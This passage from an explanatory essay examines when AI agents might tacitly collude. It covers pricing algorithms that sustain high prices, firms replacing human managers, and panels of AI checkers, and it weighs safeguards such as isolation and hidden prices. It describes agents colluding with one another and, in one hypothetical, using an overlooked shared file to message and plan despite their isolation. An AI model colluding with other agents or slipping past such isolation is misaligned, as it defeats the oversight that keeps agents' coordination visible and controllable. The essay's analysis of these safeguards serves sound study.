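| One defector is enough to ruin the plan | A single honest checker can expose it | Only where the pattern needs everyone |
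| Different histories and opposing aims | The agents have less in common | Sometimes, but differences can also encourage trade |
| Limited communication | The agents can't easily make a plan | Only if it also hides their actions |
| Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Agents can't reward or punish one another | Yes, where the pattern relies on retaliation |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Agents don't know whom to collude with, or when | Rarely |

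High prices are harder to sustain when there are many firms, but automation isn't. A firm with 50 automated rivals is under at least as much pressure to automate as a firm with two.

How much one defector matters also depends on the pattern. One seller that undercuts can bring down a high price, and one critic can expose a false answer. But in Critch's story, a firm that keeps its human managers loses business and doesn't stop other firms from replacing theirs. In the hiring loop, one applicant who writes their own application likewise has almost no effect on employers.

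Differences between agents break up patterns that depend on similarity, such as identical programs all choosing the same server. But the experiments with pricing agents suggest that the effect depends on the kind of difference. Unequal patience lowered prices, while using models from different vendors had no clear effect. In trade, differences often make cooperation worthwhile. Apple and banana farmers had more to offer each other because their skills and tastes differed.

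Limiting communication does little by itself, because sellers can track one another through public prices. Hiding those prices reduced collusion in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues.

Such limits could also fail. Suppose developers try to isolate a group of agents but overlook a file that all of them can edit. The agents could use it to exchange messages and make a plan. Nobody would have told them to cooperate, but this would not be tacit coordination, because they would be communicating explicitly.

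Of the six conditions, single decisions are the most useful against high prices, because a seller that will never meet its rival again can't threaten a price war. But a screening program can still favour machine-written text in a single decision, and an applicant can benefit without ever dealing with the employer again. Lack of shared knowledge is also a weak safeguard. Many of the Q-learning programs that reached high prices had no information about their rival except its past prices, and some didn't have even that.

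One reader of Drexler's 2022 post remarked that his conditions seem to describe a market, which has dynamics that no participant can predict or control. Markets fit those conditions only partly. They have many participants with different aims and limited knowledge, but firms deal with one another repeatedly and can often see what their rivals charge. Someone who sets up a panel of AI checkers can decide which systems communicate and keep each decision separate, whereas firms in an economy choose their own partners. Automated firms would have good reason to choose partners they can deal with quickly and often.
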